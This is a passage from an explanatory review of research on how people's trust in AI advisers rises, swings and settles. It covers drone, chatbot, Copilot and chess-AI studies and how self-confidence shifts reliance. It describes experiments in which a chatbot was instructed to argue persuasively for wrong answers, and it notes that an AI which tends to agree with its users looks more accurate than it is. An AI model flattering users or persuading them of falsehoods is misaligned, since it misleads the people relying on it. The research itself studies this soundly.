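and a 95% confidence interval reaches about 0.57s either side of the observed difference. If s were 100 points, the oscillators' true average could be anywhere from 52 points below that of the Bayesian decision makers to 62 points above it. An experiment with groups of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.8s, which psychologists usually call a large effect.

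The disbelievers scored 119 points less than the Bayesian decision makers. With 25 disbelievers, this gap would be statistically significant unless s was more than about 265 points. So in this experiment, steady distrust seems to lower scores more than fluctuating trust does, although people who are worse at the task for some other reason might also be more likely to distrust the detector.

The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting harm from swings. Someone who blindly followed the detector on 80% of trials in one half of the session and on none in the other would still average 40%. If the detector's accuracy is constant and its errors are random, following it on 40 trials in a row has the same expected result as following it on 40 spread across the session. Swings in reliance lower the expected score only if they change the total amount of reliance or lead people to follow the AI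 at the wrong times. They are more likely to harm decisions when the AI's accuracy varies and people's trust rises and falls at different times from it.

### Why ratings can swing when behaviour doesn't

Among people whose trust ratings swung, behavior may also have varied less than the ratings did. A change in trust affects what someone does only if it is large enough to change their decision about what to do next, and many people check the AI's answer however much they trust it.

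In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) show that people can choose to check an AI's output at widely different levels of trust. They asked 56 people, mostly computer science students, to judge an AI's answers to questions about seven short videos. After each answer, participants rated their trust from 0 to 4, then said whether, for a similar task in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it but check the output, or delegate the task fully.

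| Trust rating | Trials | Reject | Use and check | Delegate fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 51 | 59% | 39% | 2% |
| 2 | 122 | 46% | 52% | 2% |
| 3 | 153 | 17% | 71% | 12% |
| 4 | 64 | 0% | 58% | 42% |

Checking was the most common choice at every trust rating from 2 to 4, so someone whose trust moved back and forth within that half of the scale could easily have checked every time.

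The ratings still helped predict people's choices. When a person's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a more trusting option were about 15 times as high. But at the same level of trust, people also became more willing to delegate over the session, with the odds rising by about 22% per task. Behaviour can therefore change while trust stays the same, though some participants always saw the videos in the same order, which makes the effect of time harder to isolate. Participants were also only saying what they would do, with nothing at stake, and people in a hurry might check less than they say they would.

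How much people's opinion of the AI affects their delegation also depends on the task. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people delegated more when they thought the AI was more accurate, but that this belief mattered least for questions about images. People often delegated those questions anyway, so thinking less of the AI had less effect.

### Are oscillators really swinging?

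A person can fit the Beta model badly without swinging. Misfit will be high if their trust drops once, halfway through, and stays down, or if they move the slider carelessly while their trust stays the same. Carelessness is plausible in Guo and Yang's data, because participants also had to steer the drones with a joystick and gave three ratings after every trial, or 300 in about an hour.

The fitted weights don't settle the matter. Oscillators have values of w_s and w_f close to zero, which seems to mean that neither right nor wrong answers moved their trust. But the fitting method would give much the same result for someone who reacted strongly to every answer. Guo and Yang treat each rating as a draw from a beta distribution with mean m, whose standard deviation is

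√(m(1 − m) / (α + β + 1))

As α + β grows, the model predicts less scatter in a person's ratings. If the ratings average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, α + β has to stay near 3 to match that scatter. Over 100 trials, the weights can then average no more than about 0.03, whatever caused the scatter. So the near-zero weights mostly reflect the misfit rather than explain it.

The order of the ratings would be more informative. Suppose someone's trust never changes, but each rating contains an independent random error. The ratings would still reverse direction about two-thirds of the time, because the middle one of any three in a row is the highest or lowest that often. Drops in the ratings would be unrelated to the AI's errors.

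The fixed-rate learner described earlier, with r = 0.3, works with an AI that is right 66% of the time. The learner's trust rises after every right answer and falls after every wrong one, so it reverses direction whenever the result changes, which happens 45% of the time (2 × 0.66 × 0.34). This trust would have a standard deviation of about 20 points out of 100, probably enough to look like an oscillator's. A person like the moderator, who goes through long spells of trust and distrust, would make only a few large reversals in 100 trials.

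These patterns call for different responses. A better rating scale would help with noise, while a fast learner needs to take more of the AI's record into account. None of the three experiments tested for a regular cycle, and high misfit alone doesn't distinguish the patterns, so the 11% is best read as the share of people whose ratings were erratic. The share who swing between trust and distrust is probably smaller.

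Ratings that don't change at all seem to be much more common than swings. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed data from *Belief Updating and Delegation*, in which 240 people did ten trials on each of three tasks: grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After learning whether the AI had been right, participants estimated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases they gave the same number as before, and in 76.4% they changed it by less than five points. Some of them may have changed their minds slightly without bothering to move the slider.

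Biswas and colleagues also tried to classify each series of ten ratings by which of 13 models fitted it best. Of the series that they could classify, "no change" fitted best in 36%, a model with different learning rates for good and bad news in 26%, and plain Bayesian updating in 1%. But when they ran the same procedure on ratings simulated from known models, it identified the correct model 60% of the time for "no change", 40% for good and bad news, and between 4% and 16% for four others. They therefore treat the labels as descriptions of ratings and warn against reading them as types of people. Each series in the oscillator experiments is ten times as long, which should help, but a similar simulation would show how often the method used there misclassifies a noisy or fast-learning person.

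A label is more informative about a person if it also fits them in other tasks. Biswas and colleagues could check this for "no change". People who fitted the label in neither of their other two tasks fitted it in the current one 11% of the time, compared with 82% for people who fitted it in both. So a reluctance to move the slider is fairly stable, at least within one session. The oscillator experiments each used a single task, so we don't know whether someone who oscillates with a threat detector would also do so with a chatbot.

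Personality barely predicts who will oscillate. Bhat and colleagues compared the three groups on eight traits and attitudes. Disbelievers were less extroverted than oscillators and expected less of automation than either of the other groups. Only the difference in expectations would remain statistically significant after correcting for eight tests, and only barely. That difference is also unsurprising, because people who expect little of machines are likely to report low trust in one. No trait clearly separated oscillators from Bayesian decision makers. Oscillators did report more frustration at the end. This frustration could have caused their erratic ratings, or it could have come from working with a drone they found unpredictable or from being tired of the experiment.

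### Swings with chatbots

People using chatbots, by contrast, often can't tell whether an answer is right. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) followed 302 people who had up to half an hour to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words with help from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Before each new prompt, the writers rated from 1 to 7 how far they trusted the chatbot to support them and how confident they were that they could complete the task on their own. The researchers call the second rating self-efficacy. It is broader than confidence in a particular answer, but it is the study's closest equivalent to self-confidence.

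Park and colleagues counted a change of at least 2 points as real. If someone's last rating was within a point of their first, the researchers looked for a change of that size in between.

| Pattern | Trust | Self-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 76.5% | 56.6% |
| Rose | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| Fell | 1.0% | 27.5% |
| Fell and recovered | 5.3% | 10.9% |
| Rose and came back down | 1.7% | 1.0% |

By this measure, trust swung for 7% of writers and self-confidence for about 12%. Many more simply lost confidence in their ability to write the essay alone. On average, self-confidence fell by about 0.12 points per turn while trust rose by 0.11. Self-confidence fell more slowly among writers with higher trust.

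The researchers set the threshold at 2 points after calculating that random error would produce a difference of more than about 2.04 points in trust, or 2.08 in self-confidence, only 5% of the time. They rounded down because a threshold of 3 would have missed too much on a seven-point scale. But a writer with four or five turns has three or four ratings in the middle that could cross the threshold by chance, so error alone might explain much of the 7%, though it can't plausibly explain the 27.5% whose self-confidence fell.

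Other features of the study would hide swings. Writers took only 4.67 turns on average, and some took just one, which leaves two ratings, too few to show a reversal. The screen showed people their previous rating each time, which probably encouraged them to repeat it. Writers with stable trust started at 5.96 out of 7 on average, and anyone who starts at 6 or 7 has no room to rise by two points. The sorting rule also misses incomplete recoveries, so someone who lost four points and regained two counts as having fallen. The true share of swings could therefore be higher or lower than 7%, and it would take longer sessions to find out whether any of them repeat.

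Trust reversed more often when people used an AI for longer on harder work. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71 computer science students learning to use GitHub Copilot, a tool that writes and explains code. The students attended an 80-minute lecture with demonstrations and a short exercise, then spent ten days using Copilot to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines. After the lecture, 35 students (49.3%) said their trust had risen. After the project, 14 of those 35 said it had fallen.

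So about 20% of all the students reported a rise followed by a fall, and counting those who reported a fall followed by a rise would add a few more. Shah and colleagues set no minimum size for a change, which helps explain why their figure is higher.

| Study | People | What counts as a swing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and Yang | 130 | trust ratings fit the Beta model badly over 100 trials | 11% |
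| Park and colleagues | 302 | trust moves at least 2 points out of 7 and returns | 7% |
| Park and colleagues | 302 | self-confidence moves at least 2 points out of 7 and returns | 12% |
| Shah and colleagues | 71 | person reports a rise in trust, then a fall | 20% |

Many of the students' reversals look like learning. A student who was impressed by the demonstration and then found the tool's limits had good reasons to change their mind both times. The lecture included some of Copilot's mistakes, but the project was far harder than the exercise in class. Of the 26 students whose trust fell during the project, 54% mentioned incorrect code and 54% said that a competent programmer has to do some of the work. One asked Copilot many times to find the right file, then had to find it without Copilot.

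The averages alone would not have shown this. Average agreement with the statement "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose from 2.96 out of 5 before the lecture to 3.08 after it and 3.15 after the project, although more than a third of the students said their trust had fallen during the project.

Neither chatbot study shows whether people who swing make worse decisions, but Park and colleagues found differences in how people wrote. Those whose self-confidence fell used more of the chatbot's wording and ideas than those whose self-confidence stayed stable, and they asked it to edit their work more often. Those who lost confidence and regained it asked for feedback more often than those who never regained it, and their sense of owning the essay was between that of the other two groups. Asking for feedback may have helped them recover, or writers who already felt better may have preferred feedback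 to having the chatbot rewrite their text. Writers whose trust rose and those whose trust stayed stable did not differ on any measure of authorship. The researchers graded the essays to award bonuses but didn't compare the groups' grades, so the study doesn't show whether writers whose confidence fell and recovered wrote better or worse essays than those whose confidence stayed stable.

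## Does trust settle near the AI's real accuracy with experience?

A person's trust in an AI can be steady without matching the AI's accuracy. Someone who rates their trust in every AI at 80 out of 100, whether it is right nine times in ten or five, hasn't learnt how accurate each one is. For trust to settle near an AI's accuracy, people have to find out how accurate it is, and recent experiments with chatbots suggest that they often can't do this on their own.

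### Five conversations with an adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with much the same procedure. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were so hard that people got only about half right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and gave a final answer after each conversation. The adviser was usually a chatbot instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for an answer the researchers had chosen.

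The first four conversations gave the AI a track record. In Experiments 1 and 2, it argued for the right answer in all four, in two or in none. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, so the share of participants who switched to its answer measures how much they relied on it by then.

| Experiment | Outcome feedback | Followed adviser with 4 of 4 right | Followed adviser with 2 of 4 right | Followed adviser with 0 of 4 right |
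|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | no | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | yes | 51% | 45% | – |

With feedback, people relied much less on an AI that had been wrong every time. Without feedback, the AI's record made no detectable difference, and even the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Experiments 1 and 2 used different students at different times, but Experiment 3 randomly assigned people to get feedback or not and found the same pattern.

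The percentages are lower in Experiment 3 because participants were surer of their own answer to the last question. Experiments 1 and 2 ended with a question that the participant felt unsure of, while Experiment 3 ended with the one that the participant had been most confidently right about. The AI was therefore always wrong on that question, and everyone who followed it gave up a right answer.

Two-thirds of the people who had seen the AI get four out of four did exactly that, but it was a reasonable decision. When participants in these experiments were at least 90% confident, they were still wrong 45% of the time. Someone who starts a running count at α = β = 2 and sees four successes puts the AI's accuracy at 0.75. If the AI then disagrees with an answer that has a 55% chance of being right, the chance that the AI is the one who is right is

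(0.75 × 0.45) / (0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.55) = 0.71

The same calculation for an AI with four failures gives 0.21. Feedback therefore led people in both groups to the choice with better odds. The group with the good AI lost out only because the researchers had arranged for that AI to be wrong the fifth time.

The 61% in Experiment 1 is harder to defend. These people had learnt four times in a row that the AI was wrong, yet most still followed it on a question they felt unsure of. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. Also, on a two-option question, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because you can pick the other option.

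### Why people don't learn without feedback

People without feedback have to judge the AI's answers for themselves, and a persuasive AI affects that judgement. They might count the AI as right whenever they end up agreeing with it. In each group, the AI took the participant's side in two of the first four conversations and the opposite side in the other two. When they disagreed in Experiment 2, participants ended up agreeing with the always-right AI 83% of the time and with the never-right AI 53% of the time. The always-right AI would then seem to have been right about 3.7 times out of 4, and the never-right AI about 3.1 times. In a running count that starts with two right and two wrong answers (α = β = 2), trust would be 0.71 in the always-right AI and 0.63 in the never-right AI. For someone who knew the correct answers, it would be 0.75 and 0.25.

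Participants' estimates fit this explanation fairly well. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how often the adviser had said something wrong. Without feedback, the never-right AI got 4.0 and the always-right AI got 3.0. With feedback, the never-right AI got 5.6 and the always-right AI again got 3.0.

People kept their right answer in nearly half of their disagreements with the AI that was never right, despite its false arguments, but they still relied on it in the fifth conversation as much as anyone else did. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were sure enough to keep their answer, but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

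The experiments also removed a clue people often have in ordinary life, which is how often an adviser agrees with them. In earlier studies of human advisers, people could sometimes tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback, partly by using this clue. For example, if a person answers 80% of two-option questions correctly and their errors are independent of the AI's, they will agree with a 90% accurate AI on 74% of the questions and with an AI that guesses on 50%. Jones and colleagues chose questions so that participants were wrong half the time and the AI disagreed with them half the time, whatever its accuracy. People who know a subject well should therefore be better at spotting a bad AI than these participants were. But an AI that tends to agree with its users would look more accurate than it is.

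### Reliance that starts high

In Jones and colleagues' Experiment 4, participants sided with the AI in 83% of disagreements in the first conversation and in 90% after it had given four right answers, which wasn't a significant increase. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and to rely on the AI more after it had answered correctly. They conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and "is lost rather than gained".

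This conclusion may be slightly too strong. Confident people are easier to persuade of something true than of something false, and the AI was arguing for the truth in about 80% of the first conversations in this comparison but only half of the last ones. When the researchers compared first and last conversations with the same mix of true and false arguments, reliance rose from 74% to 90%. With another correction for this difference, the increase fell just short of statistical significance.

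Much of the early reliance on the AI came from what it wrote in the conversation, and less from a prior belief that AIs are accurate. In Experiment 3, some participants received only a one-line message stating the AI's answer, with no reasons. Among people who were going to get feedback, about 30% of those who saw only this message switched the first time the AI disagreed with them, compared with 61% to 74% of those who had a conversation.

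In Experiment 4, the adviser was either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant who had to argue for an assigned answer. Across all five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. A good record raised reliance on the AI from 55% to 90%, but raised reliance on human advisers only from 45% to 51%, an increase that may be due to chance. This fits Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people turn away from a forecasting model more readily than from a person after seeing each perform, although here people relied on the AI more from the start.

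The difference between humans and AI probably has more to do with the quality of the arguments than with people's beliefs about machines. Nobody told participants whether their adviser was a human or an AI. Of those talking to a person, 53% thought it was an AI, and they followed the advice about as often (51%) as those who thought it was human (47%). The human advisers often knew little about the question. Even when they argued for the right answer, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement, compared with 5% of the AI's. Even if feedback showed that such an adviser had been right, a bad explanation would give people little reason to expect the next answer to be right.

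Participants had no financial incentive to answer correctly and had only five short conversations with the adviser. People might learn more when they have more to lose or more time.

### Learning to read an AI's confidence

People learn more in a longer session with immediate feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, 200 people watched coloured dots move for one second, saw which colour an AI had picked as having the most dots and how confident it was, and then judged whether the AI was right. They did this 50 times, seeing the correct answer immediately after each judgement and earning a cent whenever they judged correctly. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful information.

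That information was good enough that someone who knew the pattern could have judged about 97% of the AI's answers correctly. But the pattern differed between four groups. The AI's confidence was centred sensibly in one group, too high in another and too low in a third. In the fourth it was reversed, so the AI was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence.

| AI confidence | Correct judgements, first ten trials | Correct judgements, last ten trials |
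|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By design, the AI was right only half the time, so someone who accepted or rejected everything would have scored 50%. If people's overall trust had matched the AI's accuracy, they would have accepted about half of its answers. In the standard group, people accepted 60% of the AI's answers as right in the first ten trials and 54% in the last ten. With the overconfident AI, the share fell from 67% to about 56%. Both groups closed more than half of the gap between their initial trust and the AI's real accuracy.

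To explain how people do this, the paper uses a linear-in-log-odds model. The log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. If c is the confidence that the AI reports and v is the chance of being right that the person gives it, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's baseline trust, which sets how likely they think the AI is to be right when it reports 50% confidence, and w is their sensitivity to the AI's confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the AI's confidence at face value. Someone with w = 0 ignores it, and someone with a negative w trusts the AI less when it reports more confidence.

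Participants started with an average b of 0.60 and w of 0.69. A person with these values thinks an answer given at 50% confidence has a 65% chance of being right, and one given at 90% confidence has an 89% chance.

After each trial, the person compares v with the result g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. They then adjust both numbers:

new b = b + α_b × (g − v)

new w = w + α_w × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

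This is similar to the fixed-rate learner described earlier, except that the person learns two things at once. The learning rates α_b and α_w can also differ between right and wrong answers.

Suppose the overconfident AI gives a wrong answer at 90% confidence. The result falls short of the person's expectation by 0.89. With the paper's estimated rates for wrong answers in this group (0.46 for b and 0.05 for w), b drops from 0.60 to 0.19 and w from 0.69 to 0.59. The person now gives the AI's next answer an 82% chance of being right if the AI is 90% confident, down from 89%, and a 55% chance if it is 50% confident, down from 65%. The error therefore lowers trust slightly more in answers given at 50% confidence than in those given at 90%.

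The adjustments shrink as the person's predictions improve, because g − v gets closer to zero. The predictions could improve here because the AI's confidence revealed almost all of its errors. If an AI's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right, results will keep surprising the person however long they use it, and in this model b and w will never settle.

Even in these favourable conditions, learning was incomplete after 50 trials. With the overconfident AI, b had fallen to −1.9 on average and w had risen to about 2.8. Someone with these values would still think an answer given at 60% confidence had almost a one-in-three chance of being right. The true chance was about 1%, judging by how the researchers generated the confidence scores.

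The reversed group had the most trouble. The paper calls people non-learners if their accuracy over the last 20 trials never got above 60%, and they made up 44% of this group, compared with under 15% of each of the others. The cutoff is rough, since someone guessing at random would beat it about 13% of the time. Both learners and non-learners began by assuming that higher confidence meant higher accuracy. By the end, learners had an average w of −2.15 and treated high confidence as a sign that the AI was wrong. Non-learners averaged 0.01, so they had apparently stopped treating high confidence as a sign that the AI was right, but hadn't learned that it meant the AI was probably wrong.

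This experiment probably makes learning look easier than it usually is. An AI that is right 90% of the time would make only about five errors in 50 answers, so people would have much less to learn from. They would also have less reason to try, because they would be right 90% of the time if they accepted every answer.

### When the AI gets better or worse

The AI in that experiment was equally accurate throughout. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) had 98 people use an automated aid to judge whether each of 300 images contained more blue or more orange. In one group, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100%, increasing by ten percentage points every 50 images. In the other, it fell from 100% to 50%. Participants rated their trust after every ten images and received no feedback.

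Trust fell in both groups. It dropped after a delay in the group whose aid got worse, and it also declined in the group whose aid got better, even though that group's answers became more accurate with the aid's help. A third group of 49 people then used an aid that started at 70% and reached 100% in the fourth block of images. Their trust rose over those four blocks and then levelled off.

Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust recovers poorly after people have used a very unreliable system, and that people should start with one that is right at least 70% of the time. But during the first block, people with the 70% aid trusted it less than people with the 50% aid trusted theirs. If a bad first impression caused the later decline, the 50% group should have had less trust in that block. The third group took part separately, so it may have differed from the other two for reasons unrelated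 to the aid.

Trust rose, but people still did not use the aid well. The third group was right on only 80% to 85% of images throughout. The aid was never wrong in the last three blocks, so the group must have rejected its advice on at least 15% of the images in those blocks.

*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) reports a similar experiment in which people gave a first answer before seeing the aid's advice. Trust stayed flat whether the aid improved or got worse. But when the aid disagreed with their first answer, people became slightly more likely to switch to its answer as it improved (by about 2 percentage points per block) and slightly less likely as it got worse (by about 3). The difference between the two trends was significant, but neither trend was significant on its own.

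People may have learnt nothing about the aid, even though their behaviour, unlike their ratings, seemed to follow its accuracy. Suppose someone's first answer is right 70% of the time. They will be right in 70% of their disagreements with an aid that is right half the time, but in none of their disagreements with a perfect aid. People usually feel less sure when they are wrong, so they would switch to the better aid's answer more often even if their opinion of it had never changed.

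Feedback didn't fix this in the one version of the task that included it. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, told 80 people the correct answer after each of the 300 images. Trust still didn't follow the aid's accuracy. People who started with the perfect aid trusted the aid more throughout than people who started with the 50% aid. The reported test seems to treat repeated ratings by the same person as independent, which would make this gap look more certain than it is.

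Neither of the simple learners described earlier would behave like this. A person who gave every success and failure equal weight would end up with trust near 75% in both groups, because both aids were right on 75% of images overall. A person with a high fixed learning rate would end up trusting the improving aid more. The participants seem to have formed an impression early and kept it, much like the people in Biswas and colleagues' data who gave the same number again two-thirds of the time.

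It is unclear why feedback mattered so much in Jones and colleagues' experiments and so little here. One likely reason is that the errors here were harder to notice. Four wrong answers out of four are hard to miss, but an aid whose accuracy drops from 90% to 80% makes only five more errors in the next 50 images. Jones and colleagues also measured what people did, while Holland and Neyedli measured trust with a slider that participants had to set 30 times.

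*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how far a system's accuracy has to drop before people report it. Sixty participants checked an automated system that looked for scratches on phone screens. After a training phase, its accuracy either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning, and participants pressed a button if they thought it had got worse. The table gives the drop at which half of them would have pressed the button.

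| Answers checked | Drop needed, starting at 75% accuracy | Drop needed, starting at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 points | 16 points |
| 40 | 10 points | 10 points |
| 60 | 6 points | 7 points |
| 80 | 4 points | 6 points |
| 100 | 3 points | 5 points |

The figures for 20 answers are extrapolations, since no drop was larger than 10 points. The figures for 100 answers overstate how well people detected declines. An unchanged system that is right 75% of the time will often score four points higher or lower over 100 answers by luck alone, so nobody could reliably detect a drop of three points. People were instead quick to suspect a fault. According to Tan and colleagues' model, a typical participant had a 31% chance of reporting a decline in the 75% system when nothing had changed, and a 9% chance with the 90% system. People who start with a better system raise fewer false alarms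 but take longer to notice a small decline.

### Moving towards the AI before seeing its advice

Experience can also change what people think before they see any advice. In *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran six studies, each with three sessions. People estimated companies' credit ratings, saw advice from a more accurate AI, and could then revise their estimates. Over the sessions, their first estimates moved closer to the AI's advice. According to *The Confidence Equation*, a Journal of Management Studies summary for general readers, participants saw feedback on their own accuracy and the AI's, and became more accurate.

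People still didn't defer to the AI completely. When its advice was far from their first estimate, they were more likely to revise but moved a smaller share of the way. Someone who first guessed 60 might move to 65 if the AI's estimate was 70 (half the distance), but to 70 if it was 90 (a third of the distance). Lee and colleagues explain this by anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an initial number. People showed the same pattern, slightly more strongly, with advice from a human.

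Some participants also saw the company's rating from the year before, and they moved further towards the AI's advice when it was close to that rating. People again seem to have used agreement as a sign of accuracy, which makes sense as long as last year's rating is a good guide to this year's.

The change in first estimates may reflect growing trust, or people may simply have become better at rating companies. Because the AI was accurate, anyone who improved would have moved closer to its estimates, even without thinking about the AI. Showing some participants feedback but no advice would help separate the two explanations. If people were copying the AI's way of judging, measures based on how far they revise their estimates would understate their reliance, and their first estimates would become less useful as a check on the AI's mistakes.

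### Chatbots in ordinary use

Trust came closest to an AI's real accuracy when people learnt the right answer within seconds, the AI stayed the same and the questions were all of one kind. People who use chatbots rarely have all three conditions.

Feedback is often missing because, as Jones and colleagues point out, people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know. The results of financial or career advice may take years to appear and depend on much besides the advice. Some questions, such as why a friend was upset, may never get a definite answer. Programming is a partial exception, since faulty code often fails as soon as someone runs it. The computing students whose trust in GitHub Copilot fell during their ten-day project had this kind of feedback.

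Developers also update chatbots, sometimes without users noticing. None of these experiments changed a chatbot partway through, so the closest evidence comes from the phone-screen study, where people needed to check 80 to 100 answers before half of them would report a drop of about five points, even though they were watching for one. Someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day and checks one answer in ten would take months to reach that number, and the developer may well have changed the model again by then.

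Chatbots are also better at some tasks than others. Suppose one is right on 95% of grammar questions and 60% of questions about images, and someone asks equal numbers of each. If they keep a single running count, their trust will settle at 77.5%, 17.5 points too low for grammar and 17.5 too high for images. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game, errors on one kind of question lowered bets on another kind about half as much as they lowered bets on the same kind, so people seem to keep their counts partly separate. Their trust would then be off by less than 17.5 points on each task, but more experience would not remove the error while they kept mixing the two.

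## How does confidence in oneself move as confidence in the AI changes?

In Lee and Moray's simulated pasteurisation plant, operators could control the process by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, had operators rate their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. Lee and Moray reported in 1994 that the difference between the two ratings predicted which kind of control operators used. They tended to use automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when it didn't.

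### Trust minus self-confidence

Under this rule, people can start relying more on a machine without trusting it more. Suppose the hotel-review moderator thinks the AI is right 70% of the time and her own answer is 80% likely to be right. When they disagree, she keeps her answer. If a run of mistakes then lowers her self-confidence to 60%, she will switch to the AI's answer, even though she still thinks it is right 70% of the time.

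| Situation | Trust in the AI | Self-confidence | Difference | Chance the AI is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 70% | 80% | −10 | 37% |
| After mistakes of her own | 70% | 60% | +10 | 61% |
| After mistakes by both | 65% | 50% | +15 | 65% |

The last column uses the same calculation as for disagreements in Jones and colleagues' experiments. It assumes that her estimates are accurate and that her errors are independent of the AI's. If t is the AI's chance of being right and s is hers, then

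odds that the AI is right = [t / (1 − t)] / [s / (1 − s)]

These odds favour the AI exactly when t is greater than s. So if their estimates are accurate, operators who follow their rule choose the answer that is more likely to be right, as in Li and Steyvers's model.

In the last row of the table, reliance rises even though trust has fallen, the opposite of what trust alone would predict. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) similarly points out that too little confidence in oneself can also cause over-reliance, which researchers often blame on too much trust in the AI. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025), self-confidence significantly affected how often people accepted recommendations, regardless of the AI's stated accuracy.

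The rule also means that swings in trust matter more or less depending on what self-confidence does at the same time. Suppose each varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The difference then has a standard deviation of

√(10² + 10² − 2ρ × 10 × 10)

If confidence in oneself and confidence in the AI mostly rise and fall together (ρ = 0.8), the gap between them varies by about 6 points. If one mostly rises when the other falls (ρ = −0.8), the gap varies by 19. The same swings in trust in the AI could therefore leave one person's behaviour almost unchanged and make another alternate between accepting and rejecting advice.

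### Blaming oneself for the AI's errors

*Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that people's confidence in themselves, not their confidence in the AI, guided their decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment. A hundred people who knew the rules of chess chose a move in each of 30 puzzles, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final move. The AI suggested either the best move available or the seventh best, which was always a bad one. For half of the players, it suggested the best move 80% of the time in the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the time in the last ten. The other half had the poor AI first.

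After each final move, players learnt whether it was advantageous. They then rated their own ability to make good chess moves and the AI's, each on a five-point scale. The researchers also recorded whether each player's first move was good, but didn't tell the player.

That missing information helps explain what Chong and colleagues call a "vicious cycle". A player who is unsure of their own move accepts a bad suggestion and learns that it was a mistake. If they blame themselves, their self-confidence falls, which makes them more likely to accept the next suggestion. While they accept suggestions, they get no feedback on the moves they would have made alone, so they have little chance to discover that some of those moves were better.

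Whether an error starts this loop depends on how people divide the blame. Suppose each error lowers trust and self-confidence by d points in total, and a share b of that falls on self-confidence. The difference between trust and self-confidence then changes by

b × d − (1 − b) × d = (2b − 1) × d

If b is above 0.5, an error by the AI makes the person more likely to rely on the AI. The table shows two invented players who each lose 10 points in total per error.

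| Bad suggestions followed | Mostly blames the AI (b = 0.3): trust, self-confidence, difference | Mostly blames herself (b = 0.7): trust, self-confidence, difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60, 55, +5 | 60, 55, +5 |
| 1 | 53, 52, +1 | 57, 48, +9 |
| 2 | 46, 49, −3 | 54, 41, +13 |
| 3 | no longer follows the AI | 51, 34, +17 |

Both players trust the AI less after every error, but only one of them stops following it.

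Some self-blame is reasonable, because a player who accepts a losing move has failed to see that it loses. But the move is even stronger evidence against the AI that suggested it, so trust in the AI should fall by at least as much as self-confidence. The players also never said whom they blamed. Chong and colleagues inferred blame from changes in the ratings, but players could also have rated themselves lower because losing points discouraged them.

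The same laboratory ran a similar experiment with 100 mechanical engineering students, who chose how to improve trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up bridges and roofs. In *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?*, Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan (2022) analysed the first 20 problems, when half of the students had an AI that was right 80% of the time and half had one that was right 20% of the time. Judging from the students' scores, about a third of their own first choices were good, so to do well they needed to accept the good AI's suggestions and reject most of the poor one's.

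Students with lower self-confidence relied more on the poor AI, both early and late in the session. With the good AI, self-confidence had no significant link to reliance. Actual skill had almost no relationship with reliance in either group (correlations of −0.03 and −0.04), so the students who followed bad advice most often tended to be those who doubted their ability, whether or not they were less skilled. However, with 50 students per group, a correlation weaker than about 0.28 would not reach significance, so the study could have missed modest effects.

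Self-confidence doesn't always outweigh confidence in the AI. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, both affected the students' decisions about trusses, in opposite directions, as Lee and Moray's rule predicts. The students' self-confidence fell when the AI's accuracy changed, whether it improved or worsened. If they were judging themselves by their results, an improving AI should not have lowered their self-confidence. A sudden change in the AI's behavior may make people feel they have misunderstood the task.

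### Blaming the AI for one's own errors

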